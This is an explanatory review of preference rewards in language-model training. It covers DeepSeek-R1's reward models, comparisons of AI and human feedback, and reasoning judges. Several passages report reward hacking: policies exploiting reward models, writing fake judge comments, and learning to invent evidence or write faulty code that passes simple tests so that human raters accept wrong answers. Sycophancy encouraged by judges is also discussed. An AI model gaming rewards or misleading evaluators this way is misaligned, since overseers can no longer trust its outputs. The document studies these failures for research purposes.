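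A judge's bias towards related models could do more harm. The judge and the policy were both trained from V3-Base, and DeepSeek reused part of V3's fine-tuning data for R1. DeepSeek did not take the simple precaution of choosing a judge from another model family.

### Separate models for helpfulness and safety

The helpfulness reward model had the same architecture as R1, plus a layer that outputs a score. R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained the reward model for one pass through the pairs. DeepSeek calls the loss "pairwise" without naming Bradley and Terry, but Lambert describes their formula as the canonical basis for reward models, so DeepSeek probably used it.

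R1's response consists of its reasoning and a final summary for the user. The helpfulness model scored only the summary, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. This reduces the interference but doesn't eliminate it, because GRPO gives the same advantage to every token of the response, including the reasoning.

For safety, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe" and trained a second reward model to score each response individually. Its input included both the reasoning and the summary, because harmful content can appear in either.

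The paper doesn't explain why it uses single labels, but comparisons work poorly for safety. If two responses both give instructions for making explosives, one still wins the comparison, and Bradley-Terry training raises its score. With single labels, both are unsafe. Two harmless responses can also receive the same label, whereas a comparison would push their scores apart.

GRPO loses some of this benefit because it uses only the differences in reward within a group. The safety model can steer the policy reliably only when a group contains both safe and unsafe responses.

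Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and only the matching model scored the responses. The full reward for such a prompt was

$$r = r_{\text{model}} + r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{language}}$$

where the last term is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. No prompt received both a helpfulness and a safety score, so the policy never had to trade one against the other within a single answer.

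The finished R1 was less safe than DeepSeek-V3 on two tests. On DeepSeek's own test questions, with GPT-4o as the judge and no external filter, 25.2 per cent of R1's responses were unsafe, compared with 17.6 per cent of V3's. On HarmBench, a public test where higher scores are safer, R1 scored 35.0 with its reasoning visible and 58.0 with it hidden, while V3 scored 67.0. Much unsafe content evidently remained in the reasoning, even though the safety model had scored it. DeepSeek attributes R1's weak HarmBench result to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. These figures compare finished models, so they don't measure the effect of the safety reward.

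### Why preference rewards came last

The final stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added the general prompts and preference rewards only for the last 400. If DeepSeek kept the earlier setting of 32 questions per step, the policy trained on at most 12,800 questions in those steps, so it would have seen no more than a sixth of the 78,000 general prompts available.

The researchers kept this part short because they had found that more steps with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. The KL penalty was unlikely to prevent this. Its weight in the first reinforcement learning stage was 0.001, a fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*, and the final stage kept most of the first stage's settings.

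A chart in the paper's supplement illustrates the problem over about 700 training steps. The helpfulness model's score rises, on an axis running from 3 to 5, while the policy solves a smaller share of programming problems from the competition site Codeforces on its first attempt. The axis for that share runs from 28 to 36 per cent, so the loss was at most about eight percentage points.

DeepSeek calls this reward hacking, but the chart is only indirect evidence. The helpfulness model was trained on questions that didn't involve reasoning, and Codeforces doesn't test how well a policy answers such questions. The policy might have become better at general questions while losing some programming skill. Showing that it was exploiting the reward model would have required an independent measure of the quality of its general answers, such as human ratings at several points in the run. The chart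 does support a warning that a rising preference score can hide damage to other abilities.

### What changed in the final stage

DeepSeek tested the model after each stage. The table follows R1 through both rounds of reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Dev1 | Dev2, after verifiable rewards | Dev3 | R1, after both kinds of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
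| ArenaHard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 89.1 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA, rare facts | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| C-SimpleQA, rare facts in Chinese | 58.8 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
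| Codeforces rating | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Aider-Polyglot, programming | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |

The final stage raised AlpacaEval by 25.5 points and ArenaHard by 16.7, while scores on most knowledge tests hardly changed. The exception was rare facts, where scores rose in English and fell in Chinese. The stage also did more than teach the policy which answers the judge preferred, since it raised Codeforces by 283 points and Aider-Polyglot by 8.5. These gains are substantial, although DeepSeek describes the improvements in mathematics and code as marginal.

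### How much credit the preference rewards deserve

Verifiable rewards ran for 1,300 steps before the preference rewards began, so they might have produced part of the gain on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. The earlier round of reinforcement learning is a rough comparison because it used verifiable rewards without preference rewards. It raised AIME accuracy by 15 points and AlpacaEval by 5.7, but lowered ArenaHard by 3.8. In the final stage, AIME accuracy rose by 1.7 points, while both chat benchmarks rose sharply.

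This contrast suggests that the general prompts and their rewards caused most of the jump, but the comparison isn't controlled because the two rounds started from different models. Testing the policy at step 1,300, just before the preference rewards were added, would have separated the two effects much better.

The higher benchmark scores may also overstate how much the answers improved. An AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, judged both chat benchmarks. DeepSeek had labelled its preference pairs using prompts in ArenaHard's style, so it trained the policy towards much the same criteria that GPT-4 Turbo later applied on ArenaHard.

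The final stage closed about two thirds of the remaining distance to 100 on both AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. This suggests that the matching prompt doesn't explain most of the gain; if it did, ArenaHard should have benefited more than AlpacaEval. The gain could still come from preferences that AI judges share regardless of the prompt. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which could have brought the judge's preferences closer to GPT-4 Turbo's.

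DeepSeek limited the effect of length by showing GPT-4 Turbo only the final summaries, and AlpacaEval also corrects for length, but other features of style could still affect GPT-4 Turbo's judgments.

Two results don't depend on an AI judge. On IF-Eval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions about their form, the score rose from 78.1 to 83.3. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models, R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and an experimental Gemini model on 24 January 2025. That ranking adjusted for length, formatting and tone, so style alone doesn't explain R1's success with users. But voters saw only the finished model, so we can't tell from their votes how much the last 400 steps contributed.

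R1 also outscored its own judge, DeepSeek-V3, which scored 70.0 on AlpacaEval and 85.5 on ArenaHard, above Dev3 on both. A policy can therefore write better than the judge that helps to train it, at least as assessed by another AI model.

### Other developers' versions

The *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes the closest match to R1's recipe. MiMo-VL is a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about text, images and video. Its developers call the preference part of training RLHF, but an AI model supplied the labels.

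MiMo-VL and several other models answered each prompt, and an advanced vision-language model ranked the answers in pairs. Xiaomi's researchers fitted two Bradley-Terry models to the rankings, one for text-only prompts and one for prompts with images. To reduce reward hacking, they trained the policy on the same prompts as the reward models. The reward models therefore scored answers only to prompts from their training data, though the policy's answers could still become unlike the ones in that data.

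They trained the policy with a variant of GRPO that has no clipping or KL penalty, and used preference rewards and verifiable rewards in the same stage. They rescaled all rewards to lie between 0 and 1. If that rescaling was linear, it did not change the advantages within a group, because their variant still divided by the group's standard deviation.

The combined training raised MiMo-VL's Elo rating by just over 22 points on Xiaomi's own set of real user prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge and a correction for style. This is a modest gain, since a 22-point lead corresponds to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. As with R1, the result doesn't separate the effect of the preference rewards from that of the verifiable ones.

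Most of MiMo-VL's benchmark results improved after training with mixed rewards, but its score on Video-MMMU, a test of learning from videos, fell from 53.1 to 43.3. Xiaomi's researchers also had difficulty getting the mixed run to match separate runs that each trained one skill. They suspect this happened because reasoning problems encouraged longer answers while counting and locating objects encouraged shorter ones. They also list reward hacking as a possible cause.

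*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a family of Nvidia models that were also trained with a Bradley-Terry reward model and GRPO, but the reward model's labels came largely from humans. About 46,000 of its 82,000 pairs came from the HelpSteer collections. For the rest, Nvidia's researchers had one model answer the original prompt and a stronger model answer a slightly off-topic version of it, then labelled the first answer as better without asking a judge to compare the two. This meant the reward model couldn't succeed just by recognising the stronger model's writing. Asking strong models to write subtly wrong answers didn't work.

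Nvidia's researchers used preference rewards first and verifiable rewards afterwards, the reverse of DeepSeek's emphasis. They found that preference training made answers less wordy and repetitive, which left more room for useful reasoning within the length limit. They removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts from the preference stage to avoid interference. The later training may repair damage to reasoning, but it could also undo some of what the policy learned from preferences. The researchers expect little forgetting, because the policy keeps training on its own answers and the two kinds of reward favour many of the same qualities.

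| Model | Who labelled the preferences | What gave the preference reward | Training algorithm | When preference rewards applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | AI judge | Pairwise reward model, probably Bradley-Terry | GRPO | Last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps |
| MiMo-VL | AI judge | Two Bradley-Terry models | GRPO without clipping or a KL penalty | Alongside verifiable rewards |
| Nemotron-Cascade | People, plus constructed pairs | Bradley-Terry model | GRPO without clipping or a KL penalty | Before verifiable rewards |

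The three models also differ in size, data and tests, so their results don't show which schedule works best. The problem that led DeepSeek to stop after 400 steps hasn't gone away either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published almost two years after R1's release, describes training a model with GRPO and a reward model that writes out its verdicts instead of giving a Bradley-Terry score. In the first attempt, performance on held-out prompts peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. In the second, performance levelled off early. It kept improving throughout training only with the final recipe.

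## AI feedback compared with human feedback

A fair comparison of AI and human labels requires training two policies that differ only in who labelled their preference pairs, then having people judge the results. Lee and colleagues did this in 2023, and their experiment remains the most direct evidence that AI labels can replace human ones.

### The matched experiment

People and the large PaLM 2 labelled the same answer pairs, and each set of labels was used to train a separate Bradley-Terry reward model and policy. All the policies and reward models were based on the extra-small PaLM 2. The experiment used the same judge and reward model as the pipeline, but it used REINFORCE instead of GRPO, with a trained value model as the baseline.

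Human raters then ranked different policies' answers to the same prompt, without ties. The table shows how often they preferred the first policy to the second, with length-corrected figures in brackets.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the supervised fine-tuned model | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human labels against the supervised fine-tuned model | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
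| AI labels against human labels | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

For harmless dialogue, raters judged each answer separately, because many pairs were equally safe. They rated as harmless 88 per cent of answers from the policy trained on AI labels, 76 per cent from the policy trained on human labels and 64 per cent from the supervised fine-tuned model. This was the only task on which AI and human labels gave significantly different results. A refusal counts as harmless, so these figures don't show whether the policies stayed useful.

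Training with AI labels worked this well even though the resulting reward models predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels. Accuracy was 74.2 per cent with AI labels and 79.3 per cent with human labels on summaries, 67.8 and 76.0 on helpfulness, and 69.7 and 72.1 on harmlessness. This is another case in which a reward model's accuracy poorly predicted how well the trained policy performed.

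A win rate near 50 per cent doesn't prove that two policies are equally good. Raters judged about 2,000 sets of answers in the whole study, so a single comparison could miss a difference of a few points. An AI model also helped choose which checkpoint of each policy to evaluate, which may have favoured checkpoints whose answers AI models rate highly. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither human nor AI labels produced a meaningful improvement after the correction for length.

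Lee and colleagues also tried the extra-small PaLM 2, which was no larger than the policy, as the judge. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to those of the supervised fine-tuned model 68 per cent of the time. The figure for the large judge was 71 per cent, and the difference was not significant. After the length correction, both figures were 59 per cent. But the small judge had agreed with people far less often than the large one. Averaging over both orders may have turned many of its errors into weak labels instead of misleading ones.

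Adding AI labels to human labels did not improve the policy. A policy trained on both kinds beat the supervised fine-tuned model 71 per cent of the time, and one trained on human labels alone beat it 74 per cent of the time. The difference was not significant, and raters had no clear preference between the two policies.

The main argument for AI labels is therefore their lower cost. At the study's estimated prices per label, labelling all 92,000 pairs of summaries would cost about $5,500 with the judge and $62,000 with people. The AI estimate uses GPT-4's 2023 prices, although PaLM 2 did the labelling, and it leaves out the work of setting up the judge. The human estimate uses a general annotation service's rate for reading 304 words, and it leaves out training the annotators and any extra pay for specialists.

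### Constitutional AI's results

Bai and colleagues trained their reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so their results can't show how well a policy trained without human labels would perform.

Crowdworkers talked to pairs of policies and chose the better answers. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the policies trained with AI labels less harmful than those trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The AI-label policies almost always explained their objections to a harmful request, while the human-label policies often gave a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that".

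Part of this difference comes from a change in instructions. The people who labelled the human-label policy's training data were looking for the less harmful answer, and often chose a stock refusal. The people who tested the finished policies were told to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were equally harmless. The AI-label policy, unlike the human-label policy, also started from a model already fine-tuned on less harmful answers.

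The experiment shows how quickly written principles can change a policy's aims, but new instructions for human annotators might have achieved much the same at greater expense. Training for too long on AI labels also made policies too accusatory and led them to add reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts.

### More wins but fewer satisfactory answers

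In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese company Tencent found that training on AI feedback can raise a model's win rate while making its answers worse. They had GPT-3.5 compare nine answers to each of 18,500 prompts, fitted a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss and trained a 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO. People then compared the policy's answers to 240 new prompts with the starting model's. They also marked an answer as satisfactory only if it was honest, harmless and actually helpful.

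| Policy | Win rate against the starting model | Satisfactory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 62.9% |
| Basic AI labels, early in training | 51.5% | 62.5% |
| Basic AI labels, middle | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Basic AI labels, late | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| Repaired AI labels, middle | 56.9% | 65.0% |

The policy trained with the basic labels learned to write more detailed, better-presented answers. These won comparisons in which both answers were acceptable, but the added detail introduced more mistakes. For example, when asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the policy added a commentary that misdescribed the poem.

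The judge had rewarded presentation because it often failed to identify the correct answer. Its labels matched human labels on 78 per cent of pairs for open questions, but only 56 per cent for maths and 48 per cent for multiple-choice questions.

Li and colleagues improved the labels for maths and multiple choice by giving the judge the known solutions. A correct answer automatically beat a wrong one. If both were correct, the judge compared their reasoning, and if both were wrong, they excluded the pair from training. Label accuracy rose to 80 per cent on maths and 82 per cent on multiple choice. The cost of labelling all nine answers to a prompt rose only from 0.32 to 0.35 yuan, while having three people label a single pair cost 6.3 yuan. The revised version also included 1,000 extra pairs for harmful prompts, which account for some of its improvement.

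With 240 prompts, the fall of 4.6 percentage points is a difference of 11 answers, and the repaired policy's lead over the starting model is a difference of five. The benchmark results are firmer evidence. After 360 training steps, the average score on four tests of knowledge, maths and programming had fallen from 47.3 to 39.4 with the basic labels but was still 47.3 with the repaired ones. Longer training lowered both scores. The study did not train a policy on human labels, so it can't show whether they would have avoided the problem.

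### Gains that come from a stronger judge

A gain over the supervised fine-tuned model may also reflect weak fine-tuning data more than good feedback. Many developers fine-tuned their models on answers by GPT-3.5 and then used the stronger GPT-4 as the judge. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh et al., 2024) tests what happens when GPT-4 also writes the fine-tuning answers.

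When models had first been fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers, training them on GPT-4's preferences raised most win rates by more than ten percentage points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to the same prompts, without any preference training, did as well or better for every base model. Adding GPT-4's preferences after fine-tuning on its answers brought little or no gain. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

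Preference training may be limited by the answers available to compare. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, the teacher's answers ranked around the 80th percentile and the policy's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher worked better than learning from perfectly labelled pairs of the policy's own answers, because few of those pairs contained a good answer.

Sharma and colleagues used direct preference optimisation on a fixed set of answer pairs, and the same AI model labelled the pairs and judged the results. GRPO keeps sampling new answers during training, so the policy could learn to produce answers unlike those in a fixed set, but the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy does this.

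They also warn against applying the result to human feedback. People often write short or careless examples but recognise better ones, so their preferences can add something their examples lack. This may have helped in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where the fine-tuning data for summaries came from Reddit. Raters preferred the AI-label policy's summaries to the human-written Reddit summaries 79 per cent of the time, and the human-label policy's 80 per cent of the time. Both kinds of label might have added less if the examples had been better. The comparison between AI and human labels would still be valid, because both policies started from the same model.

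### No matched test with GRPO

No published experiment appears to compare matched policies trained with GRPO on human and AI labels, so the comparison for this pipeline is an inference from studies that used other algorithms.

| Study | Who labelled the preferences | What gave the reward | Training algorithm | Who judged the policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | AI or people, on the same pairs | Bradley-Terry model | REINFORCE | People |
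| Bai and colleagues | AI for harmlessness, people for helpfulness | Reward model that learned from comparisons | Reinforcement learning, before GRPO existed | People |
| Li and colleagues | AI | Bradley-Terry model | PPO | People |
| Sharma and colleagues | AI | No separate reward model | Direct preference optimisation | AI |

GRPO could make AI feedback perform better or worse relative to human feedback. Standard GRPO magnifies small score differences, so it would strengthen any bias that a single AI judge applies to every pair. Human annotators' individual biases partly cancel, which would favour human labels. But their disagreements add random errors to the reward model, and GRPO magnifies those too. Repeating Lee and colleagues' experiment using GRPO would show which effect is larger.

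### What human labels offer, and where they fail

An AI label is only a prediction of the preference that a human label records. Someone who asked a question also knows what they wanted from the answer, which may not be clear from the prompt.

Liu, Shi and Sun describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to the next. Judgments also depend on how the developer asks for them. In *Peering Through Preferences*, a 2023 study of feedback methods, ratings of two answers conflicted with a direct ranking of them in 60 per cent of comparisons, for both human and AI annotators. Replacing people with an AI judge therefore does not remove the inconsistency.

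People also tend to reward agreement, though less than critics of human feedback often suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined three collections of human preferences. In Anthropic's collection, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did in 35.5 per cent of pairs, and less in 24.9 per cent. The figures were 28.4 and 19.8 per cent for votes on Chatbot Arena, and 15.8 and 14.3 per cent for Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. Much of the agreement people preferred was with correct claims.

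A judge's instructions can encourage flattery too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to encourage it, and had Claude Opus write scoring rubrics for them. They didn't mention flattery in the request, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A judge used these rubrics to score a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers directly during GRPO training.

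After 1,000 steps, policies trained to show these values agreed wrongly with users in 39.9 per cent of tests, compared with 36.9 per cent for policies trained on the opposite values. The gap was 0.3 points at step 10. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions. Developers can at least read a rubric and correct it before training, which is harder to do with the habits of hundreds of annotators.

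### When raters accept wrong answers

People can't penalise a mistake they don't notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters three minutes to check an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to check a program. The researchers compared policies before and after training with PPO. The reward came from models of human judgments for the passage answers, and from two simple tests that imitated the checks people usually make for the programs.

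Training barely changed how often the policies were right, but raters accepted 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with one of the two reward models for passages, and by 18.3 percentage points for programs. The policies had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers, and to write faulty programs that passed simple tests.

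The set-up makes this weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, so the policy usually couldn't find the answer, and the reward model didn't see the passage at all. Sounding convincing was therefore almost the only way to earn a higher score. Other researchers later repeated one of the passage experiments with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy then rose along with the reward.

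When they cut the passages again, the newer model's accuracy was much lower, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. The cuts may therefore not explain the whole original result. They did not repeat the human ratings or test the other two setups. The original researchers defend their design by saying that such cuts are common in practice and that real raters often have no time to read a long source.

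The same danger exists in this pipeline if the judge or the Bradley-Terry model can't see the source that an answer describes.

### What a judge may inherit from people

Developers usually train a chat model on human preferences before anyone uses it as a judge. If the annotators rewarded confident or flattering answers, the model learned to write them, and it may also favour them when it compares other models' answers. As with length bias, checking the judge's labels against human labels can't reveal a preference that people and the judge share.

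Lee and colleagues' experiment gives little information about this risk, because their PaLM 2 judges had not gone through reinforcement learning. An AI judge may still avoid mistakes that people make when they rush, since it can read a long passage in full for every pair. It is less likely to be free of preferences it learned from the people who trained it.

### Combining people and AI

The simplest way to combine human and AI labels is to pool them, but this didn't help in Lee and colleagues' experiment. They suggest training on AI labels first, then collecting human preferences on the resulting policy's answers. Other hybrids divide the work by subject, as Constitutional AI did, or use an AI model to help people judge. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), AI-written critiques helped people evaluate summaries, even though the task wasn't hard for them. *Your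 Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) describes training a small model on labelled pairs and having it label a much larger set.

Another approach is to have people label only the contested pairs, such as those where the judge's soft label is close to 0.5 or where several judges disagree. This focuses human effort where the judge is unsure, but it misses mistakes the judge makes confidently. For example, if a judge strongly prefers long notes, people would rarely see the pairs where it confidently chose a long, poor note over a better short one.

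In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested a related GRPO setup in which a cheap judge scored most answers directly, without a Bradley-Terry model, and an expert reviewed a few. The expert was a stronger AI model standing in for a person, so the results don't reflect the disagreements and oversights of human experts.

When an 8-billion-parameter policy learned to write short stories, the AI judge alone produced 8 per cent of the improvement that came from training on the expert's own scores. Repeatedly fine-tuning the judge on new expert reviews raised this to about 80 per cent, with up to 20 times fewer reviews than full expert scoring. In a variant that put the reviews in the judge's prompt, selecting reviews of the answers on which the judge's scores varied most, or differed most from the expert's, improved the judge no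 more than random selection did. The researchers chose only a handful of reviews from about 100 answers, so selection might matter more on a larger scale.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

A random sample of human labels can reveal the judge's bias and correct for it. Suppose the judge labels $N$ pairs, and both the judge and people label another $n$ pairs from the same source. With $q$ for the judge's label and $h$ for the human one, the corrected average is

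$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(h_j - q_j\right)$$

The first term is the judge's average over the large set, and the second adds the average difference between people and the judge. For example, the judge prefers the longer note in 70 per cent of 10,000 pairs. In 500 further pairs, the judge prefers the longer note 72 per cent of the time and people prefer it 51 per cent of the time. The corrected figure is 70 + (51 − 72), or 49 per cent. Pooling all the labels would give 69 per cent, because the AI labels far outnumber the human ones.

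The AI labels add more when the judge agrees with people more often. If the judge picks the longer note in every disagreement in this example, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 700 human labels. If the judge disagreed with people on only 5 per cent of pairs, the estimate would be as precise as one from about 2,100 human labels.

The same correction works for fitting a reward model. Replacing the judge's label with the human one changes the Bradley-Terry loss for a pair by $-(h - q)\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores. Adding the average of this change over the $n$ pairs to the ordinary loss gives

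$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(q_i, \Delta_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(h_j - q_j\right)\Delta_j$$

The second term widens the gap in favour of answers that people liked more than the judge did, but it also risks overfitting. A large network could memorise the few human-labelled pairs and lower this loss without limit by widening the gap within each pair, so developers would need to stop training early or penalise large scores.

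The human-labelled pairs must also be a random sample. If people label only contested pairs, the average difference applies only to those pairs, and developers have to reweight it before using it for the rest.

Several papers develop corrections of this kind. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) adapts direct preference optimisation to correct for systematic differences between an AI judge and people. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that, in image generation, correcting the AI labels worked better than using them uncorrected, especially when they differed most from human preferences. The corrected method was also competitive with training entirely on human labels, while using far fewer of them. Neither method uses a separate reward model or GRPO.

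### Why summaries don't settle other questions

Summaries are easy for an AI to judge because the source text is in the prompt, and an ordinary reader can check a short summary against it.

Judging medical or legal answers takes knowledge that the prompt doesn't contain and ordinary raters lack, so an AI judge's agreement with those raters is weak evidence that it judges well. In the clinical evaluation described earlier, AI judges' rankings correlated only weakly to moderately with those of specialist physicians. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in fields such as medicine, law and employment.

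Expertise may not settle questions about values, and the result depends on whose preferences count. Human labels depend on the people a developer recruits, while AI labels depend on the judge's training and instructions. Bai and colleagues chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and think a wider group should revise them.

Human feedback can depend on who gives it. In the data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, when users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators preferred the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. The two collections also differ in their prompts and instructions, so nationality or culture may not explain the gap. But an AI judge that matched one group on these questions would often disagree with the other.

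## Rewards without a Bradley-Terry score

A separate reward model can score any number of answers after training on a limited set of comparisons. But it copies the judge imperfectly, and it learns from answers that the policy may stop writing. Some alternatives have the judge score the policy's answers directly, while others train a reward model that reasons before it scores. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs.

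### Asking the judge directly

In one variant of their experiment, Lee and colleagues had the judge rate each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. They took the judge's probabilities for the ten numbers, rescaled them to add up to one and calculated the average rating:

$$s(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid x, y)$$

If the judge gives ratings of 6, 7 and 8 probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. Two notes can therefore get different scores even if 7 is the most likely rating for both. GRPO can only distinguish between them if their scores differ.

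On summaries, the researchers compared the directly judged policy with one trained on a Bradley-Terry model, using the extra-small PaLM 2 as the judge for both. Human raters preferred the directly judged policy 60 per cent of the time. It beat the supervised fine-tuned model in 74 per cent of comparisons, against 68 per cent for the Bradley-Terry policy. In helpful dialogue, the directly judged policy beat the supervised fine-tuned model 66 per cent of the time, even though that model was also the judge.

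Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the advantage. The reward model may lose some of the judge's knowledge when it learns from the labels. It may also become stale as the policy's answers move away from its training pairs, whereas an off-the-shelf judge was never fitted to those pairs and avoids this problem. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, but refitting the reward model on the policy's latest answers would show how much of the gap comes from staleness.

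A judge can still misjudge unfamiliar text, and a policy can learn to exploit the judge. For example, Kenton and colleagues' policy wrote fake judge comments.

Direct judging also limits how large a judge a developer can use, because every answer sampled in training needs a rating. A reward model needs the judge's labels only once, before reinforcement learning. Labelling Lee and colleagues' 92,000 pairs of summaries in both orders takes 184,000 calls, and the resulting reward model can serve many training runs. A single run of 1,000 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt, would need 512,000 direct ratings. Even so, a policy trained on direct ratings from the extra-small PaLM 2 beat the supervised fine-tuned model 74 per cent of the time, about as often as one trained with a reward model built from the large PaLM 2's labels (71 per cent). Neither figure is corrected for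 length.

### A judge that reasons before scoring

In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues at Meta used judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with GRPO on 3,000 maths problems whose answers a program can't easily check, and gave the judges no reference solutions. For comparison, they trained the same policy with rewards from public scalar reward models, which, like a Bradley-Terry model, output a number without writing anything.

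| What gave the reward | Parameters | Average accuracy on five maths competitions |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | 35.2% |
| Best scalar reward model | 7 billion | 36.1% |
| Llama 3.1 judge | 8 billion | 35.7% |
| Qwen3 judge, same model as the policy | 1.7 billion | 38.8% |
| Qwen3 judge | 32 billion | 41.9% |
| Qwen3 judge after further training | 32 billion | 43.4% |

The best judge was much larger than the scalar models, but size doesn't fully explain the results, because the smallest judge also beat the scalar models and the Llama judge did not. The last judge also benefited from its further training. Whitehouse and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem from the starting policy, and a 120-billion-parameter model labelled them correct or incorrect. GRPO then rewarded the judge for matching these labels. The scalar models had no such training on the policy's answers,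 so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same labelled answers would have been a fairer comparison.

Training a judge can bring back the problem of unfamiliar answers. Training 32-billion-parameter judges on other models' answers made them more accurate on such answers but did not improve the policy. Training also failed when the judge was no stronger than the policy. The 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy rose from 70.3 to 81.1 per cent with training, but the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy stayed at about 57 per cent.

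On open-ended prompts, the judge's advantage over scalar models was smaller. The policy trained on 1,000 real chatbot prompts, with a second copy of it as the judge. The judge compared every pair of answers in a group, in both orders, and each answer's reward was its average score. When the policy reasoned before answering, its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 43.9 per cent with the judge and 43.0 per cent with the better of two scalar models. On the hard prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, it won 8.5 per cent of comparisons, against 6.0 per cent. In creative writing, one scalar model did slightly better than the judge, at 15.8 against 14.7 per cent, but the margins of error overlap.

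Comparing every pair takes a lot of compute, so Whitehouse and colleagues also tried comparing each answer with only one other, chosen at random from the group. Making more comparisons improved results on the hard prompts but otherwise added little to what pairwise judging had already achieved.

### Training a judge on preference pairs

A developer who already has preference pairs can use them to train a reasoning judge instead of a Bradley-Terry model. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) did this with Llama 3.1 8B. The judge writes several explanations and verdicts for each pair. Direct preference optimisation then makes explanations that led to the labelled winner more likely and those that led to the loser less likely.

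On UltraFeedback, a collection of general prompts with AI labels, the judge improved only when it trained on unsuccessful explanations as well as successful ones. It chose the labelled winner 67.8 per cent of the time before training, 67.4 per cent after training on successful explanations alone, and 73.9 per cent after training on both, about the same as a Bradley-Terry model.

One of the paper's examples shows what the judge learned in training. A user asks for two ocean animals. One answer names two and the other names three. The untrained judge prefers the longer list because it is more detailed, while the trained judge takes into account that the user asked for two.

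The reasoning judge's larger advantage was on unfamiliar data, where Mahan and colleagues report a lead of 10 to 45 per cent over Bradley-Terry models. After training on pairs that test mathematics, code and logic, the Bradley-Terry model was right on about 94 per cent of similar pairs and the judge on 90.2 per cent. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the Bradley-Terry model did worse than chance, while the judge reached 87.2 per cent.

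These results measure accuracy only, since Mahan and colleagues didn't train a policy on the judge. Each verdict was a majority vote over 32 samples. For the judge trained on UltraFeedback, voting added 1.6 percentage points on that dataset and 3.8 on RewardBench. A Bradley-Terry model gives the same score every time, so voting can't improve its accuracy, but it needs only one pass.

### Keeping the Bradley-Terry formula

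A judge can also reason about and score one answer at a time, with its scores fitted using the Bradley-Terry formula. The next two methods use reinforcement learning to train the judge, which can later supply rewards for a policy.

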